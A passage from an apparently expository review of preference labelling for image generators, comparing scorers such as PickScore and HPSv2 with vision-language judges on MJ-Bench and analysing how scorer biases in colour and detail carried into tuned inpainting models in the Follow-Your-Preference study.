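| PickScore | 58.8 / 64.6 | 83.8 / 89.6 | 37.2 / 42.2 | 31.0 |
| HPSv2.1 | 47.3 / 70.1 | 67.3 / 93.5 | 18.8 / 41.3 | 55.0 |
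| ImageReward | 50.9 / 64.7 | 63.5 / 81.8 | 24.9 / 38.7 | 40.9 |
| Open vision-language models, average | 28.5 / 54.3 | 31.7 / 59.5 | 18.9 / 50.3 | 56.4 |
| InternVL-chat-v1-5 (open) | 55.3 / 67.6 | 66.3 / 65.1 | 6.3 / 60.0 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4V | 66.1 / 67.0 | 90.4 / 96.5 | 26.5 / 97.6 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 / 62.5 | 97.6 / 98.7 | 35.3 / 100.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini Ultra | 67.2 / 69.0 | 55.7 / 96.7 | 13.1 / 95.1 | 55.6 |
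| Claude 3 Opus | 57.1 / 55.9 | 11.9 / 70.4 | 13.4 / 78.9 | 57.7 |

Some entries can't be right as they stand. Leaving out ties removes only wrong answers, so it can't lower a judge's accuracy, yet the accuracy without ties is lower for Claude 3 Opus on alignment and for InternVL on quality. The figures with and without ties may come from different runs.

The three preference scorers clearly beat the average open vision-language model on alignment and quality. With ties excluded, HPSv2.1 had the highest alignment accuracy of all 21 judges, but it gave a clear verdict on only about two thirds of the alignment pairs, compared with 91% for PickScore. All three scorers were better at spotting blur than distorted limbs. On distorted limbs, accuracy with ties included was 68.2% for PickScore, 37.1% for HPSv2.1 and 34.4% for ImageReward.

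On safety, when ties are excluded, the three scorers preferred the unsafe image more often than the safe one. The open models averaged about 50%, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on the pairs it decided. If ties count as wrong, the scorers average 27.0% and the open models 18.9%. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that vision-language models are better on safety therefore depends on leaving out the many pairs those models did not decide. Gemini Ultra, for example, decided only about one safety pair in seven.

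The scorers' weakness on safety was almost entirely limited to sexual images. With ties counted as wrong, ImageReward chose the safe image in 95.5% of the pairs on crime, shock and disgust but in only 18.2% of the sexual ones. The figures for HPSv2.1 are 87.6% and 15.1%, and for PickScore 86.5% and 32.2%. This is probably because the scorers learned to reward images that match the prompt. If the prompt describes a nude, even in disguised wording, the uncovered version matches it better.

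The vision-language models also had the advantage of written instructions. Chen and colleagues told them what to check in each area, such as violence and sexual content for safety. Scorers cannot take such instructions. This matters when a scorer labels preference pairs, and generators tuned on PickScore produce more unsafe images.

PickScore also did worst of the three scorers on bias, with an ACC of 31.0%. Its ACC was between 30% and 33% for each of age, gender, race, nationality and religion. Its wide score margins, which help it decide pairs elsewhere, may explain some of this low ACC. ImageReward varied more between attributes, with an ACC of 36.8% for race and 52.8% for religion.

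### Judges that prefer the first image

Some vision-language models compare both images at once, and the order strongly affected the open ones. On alignment, InternVL was right 75.8% of the time when the better image came first and 34.8% when it came second. The 55.3% in the table is the average of the two. On quality, it chose the first image 89% of the time. Another open model, Qwen-VL-Chat, leaned towards the second image. It was right 31.1% of the time when the better image came first and 73.0% when it came second.

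A labeller with a bias like this adds nearly random labels to a dataset. A developer can detect the bias by asking about each pair twice, swapping the images the second time, as DenseDPO did with GPT o3, and can then discard pairs on which the two answers disagree.

The rating scale also affected the results. With the better image first, InternVL's alignment accuracy was 75.8% on a 0 to 10 scale but 27.6% on a 0 to 5 scale. GPT-4o stayed between 61% and 64% on every numerical scale. Scorers avoid both problems because they rate one image at a time on a scale fixed by their training.

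### Six labellers, one generator

Chen and colleagues chose six judges for the tuning experiment: GPT-4o, GPT-4V, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 Opus, InternVL and HPSv2.1. For each judge, they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with diffusion DPO on 4,200 preference pairs for alignment, 1,200 for safety and 2,200 for bias. These datasets are small compared with Pick-a-Pic v2 or Syn-Pic. They did not tune for image quality.

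Chen and colleagues wrote 100 test prompts for each area. Every tuned generator made an image for each prompt, once from the same random seed and again from different seeds. Three of the paper's authors rated the six images side by side, and the team converted the ratings to ranks from 1 (best) to 6. They discarded 17.8% of the reports because the rater's confidence was below a set level. The table shows the average rank, followed by the share of first places.

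| Labels from | Alignment | Safety | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.50 (17.2%) | 1.89 (17.4%) | 2.10 (21.6%) |
| GPT-4V | 2.68 (16.0%) | 1.94 (16.8%) | 2.57 (16.8%) |
| Gemini Ultra | 2.54 (14.9%) | 1.64 (19.0%) | 2.44 (16.2%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.62 (15.3%) | 2.10 (16.2%) | 2.86 (11.6%) |
| InternVL | 3.05 (16.9%) | 2.35 (15.3%) | 2.70 (14.5%) |
| HPSv2.1 | 2.35 (19.7%) | 2.39 (15.4%) | 2.21 (19.3%) |

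Six images ranked without ties have an average rank of 3.5. The average ranks across the six generators are 2.62 for alignment, 2.05 for safety and 2.48 for bias, so the raters must often have tied images. If all six generators were equally good, each would get 16.7% of the first places, and most are close to that. The labels seem to have made only modest differences, possibly because there were few pairs.

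Chen and colleagues write that the human ranking broadly agrees with the judges' test accuracy. That is true for safety, where the order of accuracy without ties was GPT-4o, GPT-4V, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 Opus, InternVL and HPSv2.1. The human order was the same except that Gemini Ultra was first instead of third.

On alignment, the judges' accuracy agrees only weakly with the raters' ranking of the generators tuned on their feedback. The raters ranked HPSv2.1's generator first, and HPSv2.1 was also the most accurate judge without ties, but it was the least accurate of the six with ties. InternVL was third in accuracy without ties, but the raters ranked its generator last, possibly because InternVL tends to choose the first image. When all six generators started from the same seed, HPSv2.1's generator lost its lead, ranking 2.21 behind Gemini Ultra's at 2.15 and GPT-4o's at 2.16.

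On bias, the judges' ACC ranking and the raters' ranking barely agreed. GPT-4V ranked first on ACC but fourth with the raters, who put Claude 3 Opus last and HPSv2.1 second, although they were third and fifth on ACC. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues gave the vision-language judges different instructions for the test and for tuning. In the test they asked how likely the person shown was to have the occupation, and in tuning they asked how stereotyped the images were. A judge can do one of these tasks well and the other badly. HPSv2.1 can't follow either instruction, so its second place probably reflects better pictures in general.

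The comparison doesn't include untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 or a version tuned on human labels, so it ranks the six judges against each other but doesn't show whether any of them improved the generator.

A smaller comparison repeated the tuning with DDPO, a reinforcement learning method. The generator tuned on Claude 3 Opus's feedback worsened from an average rank of 3.00 with DPO to 5.17 with DDPO, while GPT-4o's hardly changed, from 2.20 to 2.28. Chen and colleagues conclude that DPO is the more stable method. However, the GPT-4V generator's share of first places rose from 17.7% with DPO to 23.4% with DDPO.

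Chen, Wen and colleagues (2025) published a later version of *MJ-Bench* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It adds two areas, composition and visualization, and repeats the main findings that closed vision-language models give the best feedback on average and that small scorers beat open vision-language models on alignment and quality.

### Newer scorers and judges

Open vision-language models have improved a great deal since then, and *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares them with scorers. In one test, the judge saw a single image with two prompts, one correct and one slightly wrong, such as "two dogs beside a green bus" and "two green dogs beside a bus", so the image's beauty couldn't influence the answer. Su and colleagues also measured agreement with human preferences on ImageReward's test data. Random guessing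 would score 50% on every test.

| Judge | Human preference | Word order (Winoground) | Spatial relations (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, not tuned on preferences | 56.6 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

The three older scorers perform at chance level on spatial relations. This supports the earlier guess about why RankDPO and CaPO left SDXL's position score on GenEval unchanged.

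Qwen2.5-VL-7B has far better visual accuracy than any of the scorers but predicts human preferences about as badly as plain CLIP, which scored 57.1%. HPSv3 predicts preferences well but has poor visual accuracy. Su and colleagues name Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's base model and conclude that preference training destroyed much of its visual ability. Ma and colleagues, who built HPSv3, say the base was Qwen2-VL, so part of the gap in visual accuracy may come from comparing two different versions. Su and colleagues found the same loss when they trained another model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's data.

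They tried several standard remedies. Training only a few of the model's layers, or a small set of added weights, helped little. Averaging the trained model's weights with the original's didn't help either. Training the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the picture is good preserved most of its vision, but the model predicted preferences about 2 points less well.

Su and colleagues' own solution, CrossPairs, adds training examples that pair one image with a right and a wrong prompt, taken from existing question-answering data. The resulting scorer did better on both kinds of test. Generators trained by reinforcement learning with this scorer as the reward improved on GenEval by an average of 5.5%, more than with HPSv3, which had learned from six times as many preference pairs. Su and colleagues didn't use their scorer to label preference pairs for DPO.

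*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) scores how well an image matches its text separately from how appealing the image itself is. It reports that the combined scorer beats PickScore by nearly 10% on average across two sets of human choices.

On pairs from recent generators, the older scorers perform close to chance. The developers of *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) chose pairs from systems such as GPT-image-1 and Imagen 4 that human experts agreed on and that were hard for current judges. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports accuracy on the benchmark's text-to-image pairs of 53.0% for ImageReward, 54.6% for HPSv2 and 57.4% for PickScore. These figures are lower than they would be on ordinary pairs because of the selection, but they are consistent with Ma and colleagues' argument that scorers trained on older images judge newer ones badly.

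*AutoRubric-T2I* also reports higher results on the Pick-a-Pic test data, with 63.8% for PickScore and 70.5% for HPSv2. PickScore's lower result is odd because it was trained on Pick-a-Pic, and 70.5% is exactly what Kirstain and colleagues reported for PickScore, so the two entries may have been swapped.

The benchmark is also hard for vision-language judges. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, the best judge in MJ-Bench, averages 59.7% over this benchmark's four tasks, which also include image editing and reasoning. On WISE, a group of prompts that require background knowledge, the vision-language judges score between 47% and 66%, while PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 score between 55% and 58%.

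The test labels can also be wrong. For *RubricRM* (2026), three experts relabelled pairs from another benchmark, GenAI-Bench, and the researchers kept only the pairs where all three agreed with the original label.

Vision-language models do much better on narrow questions than on overall preference. Ban and colleagues split 100 real user prompts into 1,810 yes-or-no questions, made one image per prompt with SD3-Medium and had a person answer every question. Gemini 3 Flash matched the person's answer 93.0% of the time, and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, matched it 91.9% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with accuracy on pairs, because a model can match many answers by giving the more common one.

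Ban and colleagues score the answers by making some questions depend on others. For the prompt with the dogs and the bus, a model would first check that there is a bus. If there isn't, the question about its colour counts as failed without being asked, so the image can't get the point for having a green field.

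## The inpainting study: nine scorers and the biases they passed on

MJ-Bench's tuning experiment had no untuned generator for comparison, and only one of its six judges was a scorer. Yuan and colleagues filled both gaps in *Follow-Your-Preference* (ICLR 2026, listed there as *Image Inpainting with Preference Alignment*). They made a separate set of preference pairs with each of nine scorers, tuned two generators on each set, and rated every result with all nine scorers and GPT-4. For each generator, only the scorer changed between runs, so any difference in the results comes from the scorer's labels or from chance. An extended version, *Follow-Your-Preference++*, published in June 2026, adds more ways of combining scorers and a second task.

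### Filling in part of a picture

Inpainting replaces part of an existing image. The user masks a region and writes a prompt, and the generator fills the region with something that fits both the prompt and the surroundings. For example, if the user masks the middle of a kitchen table in a photograph and writes "a bowl of oranges", a good result shows a bowl of a plausible size, lit from the same side as the rest of the kitchen, with no visible seam at the edge of the mask.

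*PrefPaint* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already tuned an inpainting model to what people prefer, using reinforcement learning and a reward model trained on nearly 51,000 images annotated with human preferences. Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of annotation, so they used publicly available scorers.

The study tuned two very different base models. BrushNet is a diffusion model with a U-Net, an older type of image network, and a separate branch that processes the masked picture. FLUX.1 Fill is the inpainting version of FLUX, a transformer trained with flow matching.

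### Nine scorers and a random control

For each prompt and masked picture in the public BrushData dataset, the base model made 16 candidates from different random seeds. A scorer rated all 16, and the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates became the preference pair. Every run used the ordinary DPO loss with $\beta = 2{,}000$, a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ and 2,000 training steps.

Eight of the nine scorers appeared in earlier experiments: PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3, ImageReward, VQAScore, UnifiedReward, CLIPScore and an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt. The ninth, Perception Encoder, is a newer network trained, like CLIP, to match images with texts.

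GPT-4 received the original picture, the mask, the prompt and the result, and rated the result out of 100, with up to 40 points for looks, 30 for structure (including the seam at the edge of the mask) and 30 for the match with the prompt. Yuan and colleagues also tuned each generator on pairs with randomly chosen winners, as Karthik and colleagues had done with Syn-Pic's images.

The table gives results on BrushBench, one of two inpainting benchmarks in the study. The last row combines all nine scorers.

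| Labels from | BrushNet: GPT-4 | BrushNet: HPSv2 | BrushNet: PickScore | FLUX.1 Fill: GPT-4 | FLUX.1 Fill: HPSv2 | FLUX.1 Fill: PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 79.4 | 27.51 | 22.13 | 83.9 | 27.48 | 22.33 |
| Random choice | 79.2 | 27.50 | 22.13 | 83.5 | 27.48 | 22.33 |
| CLIPScore | 79.7 | 27.58 | 22.15 | 83.9 | 27.49 | 22.33 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 81.6 | 27.59 | 22.22 | 84.0 | 27.52 | 22.34 |
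| ImageReward | 80.3 | 27.67 | 22.15 | 84.2 | 27.52 | 22.34 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 27.32 | 22.25 | 84.2 | 27.53 | 22.34 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 27.82 | 22.14 | 84.7 | 27.61 | 22.36 |
| VQAScore | 78.9 | 27.53 | 22.13 | 83.9 | 27.49 | 22.33 |
| UnifiedReward | 80.3 | 27.56 | 22.16 | 84.0 | 27.49 | 22.33 |
| Perception Encoder | 80.3 | 27.52 | 22.18 | 84.0 | 27.48 | 22.33 |
| HPSv3 | 80.6 | 27.76 | 22.18 | 84.6 | 27.53 | 22.34 |
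| Ensemble of all nine | 82.2 | 27.80 | 22.23 | 84.6 | 27.56 | 22.35 |

Random labels changed almost nothing on BrushBench. GPT-4's rating fell by 0.2 points for BrushNet and 0.4 for FLUX.1 Fill, and the scorers' ratings barely changed. The second benchmark, EditBench, is noisier, and random labels gave BrushNet the highest VQAScore there of any run in the comparison, 6.92, up from 6.77 before tuning.

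Tuning BrushNet on pairs ranked by PickScore raised its GPT-4 rating by 3.3 points but pushed its HPSv2 score below that of the untuned model. Tuning it on pairs ranked by HPSv2 clearly raised the HPSv2 score but raised the GPT-4 rating by only 0.5 points. A developer who compared the two tuned models by HPSv2 score alone would have kept the one that GPT-4 rated lower.

The ranking changed with FLUX.1 Fill. HPSv2's pairs gave the highest GPT-4 rating, 84.7, and PickScore's gave 84.2. These differences are much less reliable. The extended paper reports standard deviations of about 0.4 points for GPT-4's ratings of each untuned model, apparently from repeated ratings, so a gain of 0.8 over the untuned FLUX.1 Fill is weak evidence of improvement at best. The learning rate was also probably too low to change this model much. Yuan and colleagues chose a rate 100 times higher when they later searched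 for the best settings for the ensemble on FLUX.1 Fill.

The shared settings may also have helped PickScore, since the later search selected the same settings for it on both generators. For HPSv2 on BrushNet, the search selected a learning rate 100 times higher and a $\beta$ twice as large. PickScore's lead on BrushNet could therefore be partly due to the settings as well as to the labels.

### Scorers that fail their own test

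Tuning a generator on pairs ranked by a scorer should at least raise that scorer's own rating of the generator. But when FLUX.1 Fill was tuned on pairs ranked by CLIPScore, VQAScore or Perception Encoder, that scorer's rating fell by a tiny amount on at least one benchmark. With each of the other six scorers, the rating rose on every benchmark.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the failures to the coarse training of CLIP and Perception Encoder and to VQAScore's simple yes-or-no question. Another possible reason is that none of the three learned from human preferences. They measure how well the picture matches the text, and 16 attempts at a bowl of oranges may all match it. If so, the ranking is mostly chance, and training on it is much like training on random labels. The GPT-4 ratings are consistent with this explanation, since VQAScore's pairs scored 0.3 points below random ones on BrushNet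 and 0.3 above on FLUX.1 Fill.

VQAScore was more useful in the studies by Karthik et al. and Lee et al., where the generators drew whole images from prompts and often failed to follow them. A text-matching scorer probably helps more when the candidate images differ in what they show.

### Bright and intricate, or dim and plain

Yuan and colleagues looked through the tuned models' pictures and saw that training on HPSv2's pairs consistently gave bright lighting, busy, detailed compositions and vivid colours, while training on PickScore's pairs gave dimmer light, simpler compositions and muted colours. To measure this difference, they asked GPT-4 to rate the BrushBench results for brightness, intricacy and vividness, with higher numbers meaning more of each.

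| Generator | Labels from | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | Ensemble | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Ensemble | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

HPSv2 is highest and PickScore lowest in every column. The gaps are wide for BrushNet (nearly 11 points on colour) but about one point or less for FLUX.1 Fill. Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, put the three in the same order on every measure, with smaller gaps.

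The comparison leaves out the untuned generators, so it shows how much BrushNet's results differed between the two scorers but not how much each scorer contributed to the difference. The HPSv2 scores suggest that both contributed. Compared with the untuned model, BrushNet scored higher on HPSv2 after training on HPSv2's pairs and lower after training on PickScore's.

Other work finds the same biases in generators tuned directly on scorers through reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Hong, Kao and colleagues, describes over-saturated, unrealistic pictures from a generator that its developers tuned on HPS. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, after tuning on PickScore, kept only 55% of the base model's colour energy, a measure of how much the colours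 in a picture vary. The muted colours account for little of the gain in PickScore, since recolouring the base model's images to match the tuned model's recovered only 8% of it.

HPSv3 has a related weakness. In one example from *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), it scores a colour image above a correct one for a prompt that specifies black and white. The researchers trained a policy to choose a generator's sampling settings with HPSv3 as the reward. The policy also learned to ignore small but important details of the prompt. For most settings, its win rate rose with HPSv3 as the judge and fell with Gemini as the judge.

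### Where the tastes come from

In the extended paper, Yuan and colleagues trace the difference to the human choices each scorer was trained on. They drew 1,000 preference pairs from HPDv2, the training data for HPSv2, and 1,000 from Pick-a-Pic. GPT-4 rated every image on the same three qualities. The table shows the winners' average rating minus the losers'.

| Training data | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
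|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

In HPDv2, people tended to choose the more intricate and more vivid image. A scorer trained to predict those choices would learn to reward both qualities, which convincingly explains HPSv2's bias toward them.

The training data explains PickScore less well. Winners and losers in Pick-a-Pic are almost equal on all three qualities, so a scorer trained on them would be indifferent to those qualities. Such a scorer would look muted next to HPSv2, but it wouldn't pull BrushNet's HPSv2 score below its starting point or remove nearly half of a generator's colour energy. PickScore may have learned to penalize vivid colour among images that are otherwise equally good, which wouldn't appear in an average over all pairs.

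How the training data was collected may also matter. According to *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), the two images in each HPDv2 pair come from different generators. If the stronger generators also tended to make brighter and more detailed pictures, HPSv2 could have learned to treat brightness and detail as signs of a better generator. Those signs are not informative here because all 16 candidates come from one model.

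### Why the base model matters

Yuan and colleagues attribute the different rankings on the two generators to how each one's pictures looked before training. BrushNet's pictures were already vibrant, so training on HPSv2's labels gave them excessive light and unnatural colour, while training on PickScore's labels toned them down. FLUX.1 Fill's pictures were plainer, and training on HPSv2's labels improved them.

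A small invented model shows how this works. Suppose people like pictures best at a colourfulness of $c^*$, and their liking falls with the square of the distance from that point. If the generator starts at $c_0$ and tuning shifts it by $\delta$, their liking changes by

$$\delta\,\big[\,2(c^*-c_0)-\delta\,\big]$$

Suppose the ideal colour level is 50, and a plain generator is at 45 and a vivid one at 55. Adding 4 points of colour changes people's liking by +24 for the plain generator and −56 for the vivid one. Removing 4 points swaps these values. The same labels from the same biased scorer can therefore help one model and harm the other.

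The colour ratings partly support this. After BrushNet was trained on PickScore's pairs, its composition and colour ratings were within about a point of those for FLUX.1 Fill, which GPT-4 rates higher overall.

PickScore's labels didn't hurt the plainer FLUX.1 Fill, although the explanation suggests they might. GPT-4's rating rose by 0.25 points on BrushBench and 0.1 on EditBench. PickScore's labels reflect quality as well as a colour bias, and the colour shift on this generator was probably too small to do harm. HPSv2's pairs raised FLUX.1 Fill's PickScore slightly more than PickScore's own pairs did, apparently because the two scorers' rankings differ less on plain pictures than on vivid ones.

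### More candidates and more samples

The researchers then searched for the best $\beta$ and learning rate, and picked HPSv2, PickScore and the ensemble to test the effect of scale. They varied the number of candidates per prompt while holding the amount of training data fixed, and then did the reverse.

Scoring more candidates widens the gap between the best and worst scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the top of 4 candidates is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the top of 16 is 1.77 above it. Going from 4 to 16 candidates increases the average gap between winner and loser from about 2.1 to 3.5 standard deviations, which makes the label more reliable as measured by the scorer.

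Ranking more candidates amplifies the scorer's bias along with the useful signal. If the correlation between colourfulness and score is 0.3, the winner is on average 0.6 standard deviations more colourful than the loser with 4 candidates, and 1.1 with 16. More training samples have a similar effect, since random label errors tend to cancel but a consistent bias towards colour doesn't.

HPSv2's results followed this pattern. As the number of candidates or samples increased, the generators tuned on its pairs kept scoring higher on the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, but GPT-4's rating of them fell markedly in the later stages. In the invented model, this corresponds to $\delta$ passing the ideal. Adding 4 points of colour helps the plain generator, but adding 12 leaves it worse than before, with a change of −24.

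PickScore's pairs scaled well, but not as far as the ensemble's. As the PickScore data grew, ImageReward and HPSv2 scores each moved in opposite directions on BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. Yuan and colleagues found the ensemble best across both benchmarks, both generators and both kinds of scaling.

### Averaging the ranks

Each of the nine scorers ranks the 16 candidates from 1 (best) to 16. An image's ensemble rank is the average of its nine ranks. The image with the lowest average is the winner, and the image with the highest is the loser.

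This is the counting rule behind Syn-Pic in another form. An image with rank $r$ among $N$ candidates has beaten $N - r$ of them, so its win share is

$$\phi = \frac{N - \bar r}{N - 1}$$

where $\bar r$ is its average rank. Picture $A$ in the example with the dogs and the bus had ranks of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 from the five scorers. Its average rank is 1.6 and its win share is 0.8, as before. The evidence about this ensemble therefore also applies to Syn-Pic's way of ranking.

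On GPT-4's ratings in the first comparison, the ensemble came second in three of four tests (two generators on two benchmarks) and sixth among the labellers in the fourth, FLUX.1 Fill on EditBench. PickScore alone did better for BrushNet, and HPSv2 alone did better for FLUX.1 Fill. The ensemble's advantage is that a developer doesn't need to know in advance which scorer suits the generator.

Averaging doesn't cancel the biases completely. On BrushNet, the ensemble's results lie about three quarters of the way from PickScore to HPSv2 on composition and colour, and even further towards HPSv2 on brightness, though the paper describes them as "squarely between the two" scorers. More of the nine scorers are probably biased like HPSv2 than like PickScore. For example, training on HPSv2's pairs also raised HPSv3 and ImageReward scores on both generators.

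With its best settings, the ensemble raised GPT-4's rating on BrushBench from 79.4 to 83.1 for BrushNet and from 83.9 to 87.6 for FLUX.1 Fill. On EditBench, the rating rose from 57.0 to 61.2 for BrushNet and from 67.0 to 72.3 for FLUX.1 Fill. Part of the gain over the first comparison came from better settings, and BrushNet's 83.1 on BrushBench is only 0.3 points above what it reached with PickScore's pairs without any search for better settings.

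Most of the improvement was in aesthetics. BrushNet gained 3.7 points, 3.2 of them for aesthetics, 0.4 for matching the prompt and almost none for structure. For FLUX.1 Fill, aesthetics made up about two thirds of the gain. Qwen3-VL also rated both tuned models higher, but the gains in its scores were spread more evenly over the three criteria. The lead held when GPT-4 used other weights for the criteria, including weights it chose itself.

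The improvement was smaller for BrushNet on *I Dream My Painting*, a separate inpainting dataset. GPT-4's rating rose by 1.1 points for BrushNet and 2.9 for FLUX.1 Fill.

Yuan and colleagues retrained both models with a single fixed $\beta$ and learning rate to show that the search wasn't essential. For BrushNet, the fixed values are the same ones the search had chosen, and the BrushBench result matches, at 83.1. But the EditBench rating is 72.4 instead of 61.2, so one of those two ratings must be wrong.

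### What people chose

The case for the ensemble depends heavily on GPT-4. The conference paper acknowledges that part of its analysis assumes GPT-4 is an ideal evaluator. As a check, volunteers chose the better inpainting result in each of 500 pairs. GPT-4's choices matched theirs 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPSv2, 80% each for PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, and 77% for ImageReward.

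HPSv2 agreed with people about as often as PickScore did, but BrushNet improved much less, by GPT-4's ratings, when trained on HPSv2's labels. A scorer's agreement with people on a mixed set of pairs is a weak guide to how useful its labels are for training, because picking the highest- and lowest-scored of 16 candidates selects for whatever the scorer overrates.

In a separate blind study, 30 volunteers compared the tuned FLUX.1 Fill with eight existing inpainting models, using 100 randomly chosen pairs for each. The last column gives GPT-4's BrushBench rating of each existing model; the tuned FLUX.1 Fill scored 87.6.

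| Rival model | Tuned FLUX.1 Fill preferred | Tie | Rival preferred | GPT-4's rating of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrDiffusion | 84% | 7% | 9% | 34.3 |
| Blended Latent Diffusion | 75% | 11% | 14% | 71.8 |
| ControlNet inpainting | 75% | 15% | 10% | 74.2 |
| PrefPaint | 70% | 20% | 10% | 80.3 |
| HD-Painter | 62% | 23% | 15% | 85.0 |
| Stable Diffusion inpainting | 60% | 25% | 15% | 79.0 |
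| ASUKA | 58% | 29% | 13% | 75.1 |
| PowerPaint | 47% | 35% | 18% | 78.2 |

People preferred the tuned model in every comparison, but they ranked its rivals differently than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 rated HD-Painter highest of the eight rivals, yet people chose it over the tuned model less often than they chose PowerPaint. The aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and HPSv3 also rate HD-Painter highest of the eight on BrushBench, so GPT-4 may have some of the same preferences as the scorers.

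People also preferred the tuned models to what were apparently their own untuned versions. They chose the tuned FLUX.1 Fill 45% of the time and the untuned one 15%, with 40% ties. For BrushNet, they chose the tuned model 40% of the time and the untuned one 17%, with 43% ties. These margins are larger than those people gave to CaPO, but the results aren't directly comparable because this study allowed ties and CaPO's forced a choice.

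PrefPaint started from a different base model, so its poor result doesn't show that human labels are worse than scorers' labels. The studies also don't compare BrushNet tuned on HPSv2's pairs with BrushNet tuned on PickScore's, which would be the best test of the bias finding. The claim that people would find the HPSv2 version garish is based on GPT-4 and on the researchers' inspection of the images.

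### The hacking that remained

In the extended paper, Yuan and colleagues conclude that the plain ensemble still suffers from reward hacking, and they try three remedies: removing the weakest scorer, weighting the scorers unequally, and replacing the DPO loss with one that sets a finite target.

The researchers dropped VQAScore as an invalid signal because it had failed its own test and had not produced useful pairs. The weighted versions base each scorer's weight on GPT-4's rating of the generator tuned on that scorer's pairs. They use the rating either directly or after a softmax, which changes the relative sizes of the weights.

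The third remedy, CaEN, builds on CaPO. Yuan and colleagues object that CaPO's calibration ignores differences in spread between scorers, so CaEN replaces CaPO's calibrated scores with the plain ensemble's win shares. The difference between the winner's and loser's shares becomes the target in CaPO's version of the IPO loss.

If the winner's average rank among 16 candidates is 3 and the loser's is 13, their win shares are 0.87 and 0.20, so the target gap in implicit reward is 0.67. If the scorers disagree more and the average ranks are 6 and 10.5, the target gap is only 0.30. With a single scorer, the winner beats all 15 others and the loser beats none, so the target gap is always 1, as in IPO. Disagreement between scorers therefore limits how far the generator moves on a pair.

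| Ensemble version | BrushNet: GPT-4 | FLUX.1 Fill: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of ranks, DPO loss | 83.05 | 87.61 |
| Without VQAScore | 83.66 | 88.97 |
| Direct weights | 83.48 | 89.19 |
| Softmax weights | 83.14 | 88.15 |
| CaPO | 83.66 | 88.50 |
| CaEN | 83.72 | 88.54 |

Every variant scored higher than the plain ensemble. On FLUX.1 Fill, CaPO lowered the HPSv2 score from 28.74 to 28.40 while GPT-4's rating rose, as one would expect if some of the earlier HPSv2 score came from reward hacking. CaEN did better than CaPO on most of the scorers, but GPT-4 rated the two almost equally.

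The direct weights cast doubt on these differences. GPT-4's ratings for the nine FLUX.1 Fill runs range only from 83.9 to 84.7, so if the ratings themselves serve as weights, the weights differ by at most about 1%. Such weights would change the winner or loser only when two candidates were almost tied. Yet this version scored 1.6 points higher than the equal-weight ensemble, the largest gain in the table. If two nearly identical sets of pairs can produce results that far apart, gains of about one point from the other variants could also be chance. The comparison also favours the weighted versions, because GPT-4 both supplied the benchmark ratings used for the weights and judged the results.

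Yuan and colleagues inspected the images and found that CaEN amplifies the biases the scorers share, probably because a narrow win counts as much as a large one. To offset this, they gave extra weight to CLIPScore and Perception Encoder, two scorers they had earlier judged unreliable as evaluators. These two may help because they have no strong bias in colour or detail. The gain from CaEN comes from the new loss and the adjusted weights together, and the paper doesn't separate their effects.

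### Removing objects

For object removal, the user masks an unwanted object and the generator fills the space with believable background. A scorer's bias toward intricate content could make the results worse, since the best fill is often a plain wall or empty grass.

Yuan and colleagues made 16 candidates for each picture in RORem, an object-removal dataset, left the prompt empty and trained for 800 steps. They tested the models on 600 masked pictures from another dataset. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look, so lower is better. Background PSNR measures how closely two pictures match pixel by pixel, so higher is better.

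| Model | CLIPScore | Background PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | 87.6 | 43.4 | 0.082 |
| BrushNet, tuned | 89.9 | 43.8 | 0.071 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 92.7 | 43.8 | 0.051 |
| FLUX.1 Fill, tuned | 93.5 | 44.1 | 0.047 |

Both models improved on all three measures. The paper attributes this to tuning that suppresses invented content in the masked region. The reported overall PSNR also rose, from 0.1 to 1.3 for BrushNet and from 3.6 to 4.4 for FLUX.1 Fill. By the usual definition, a PSNR near zero means an error almost as large as the difference between black and white, so these numbers probably come from an unusual calculation or a mistake.

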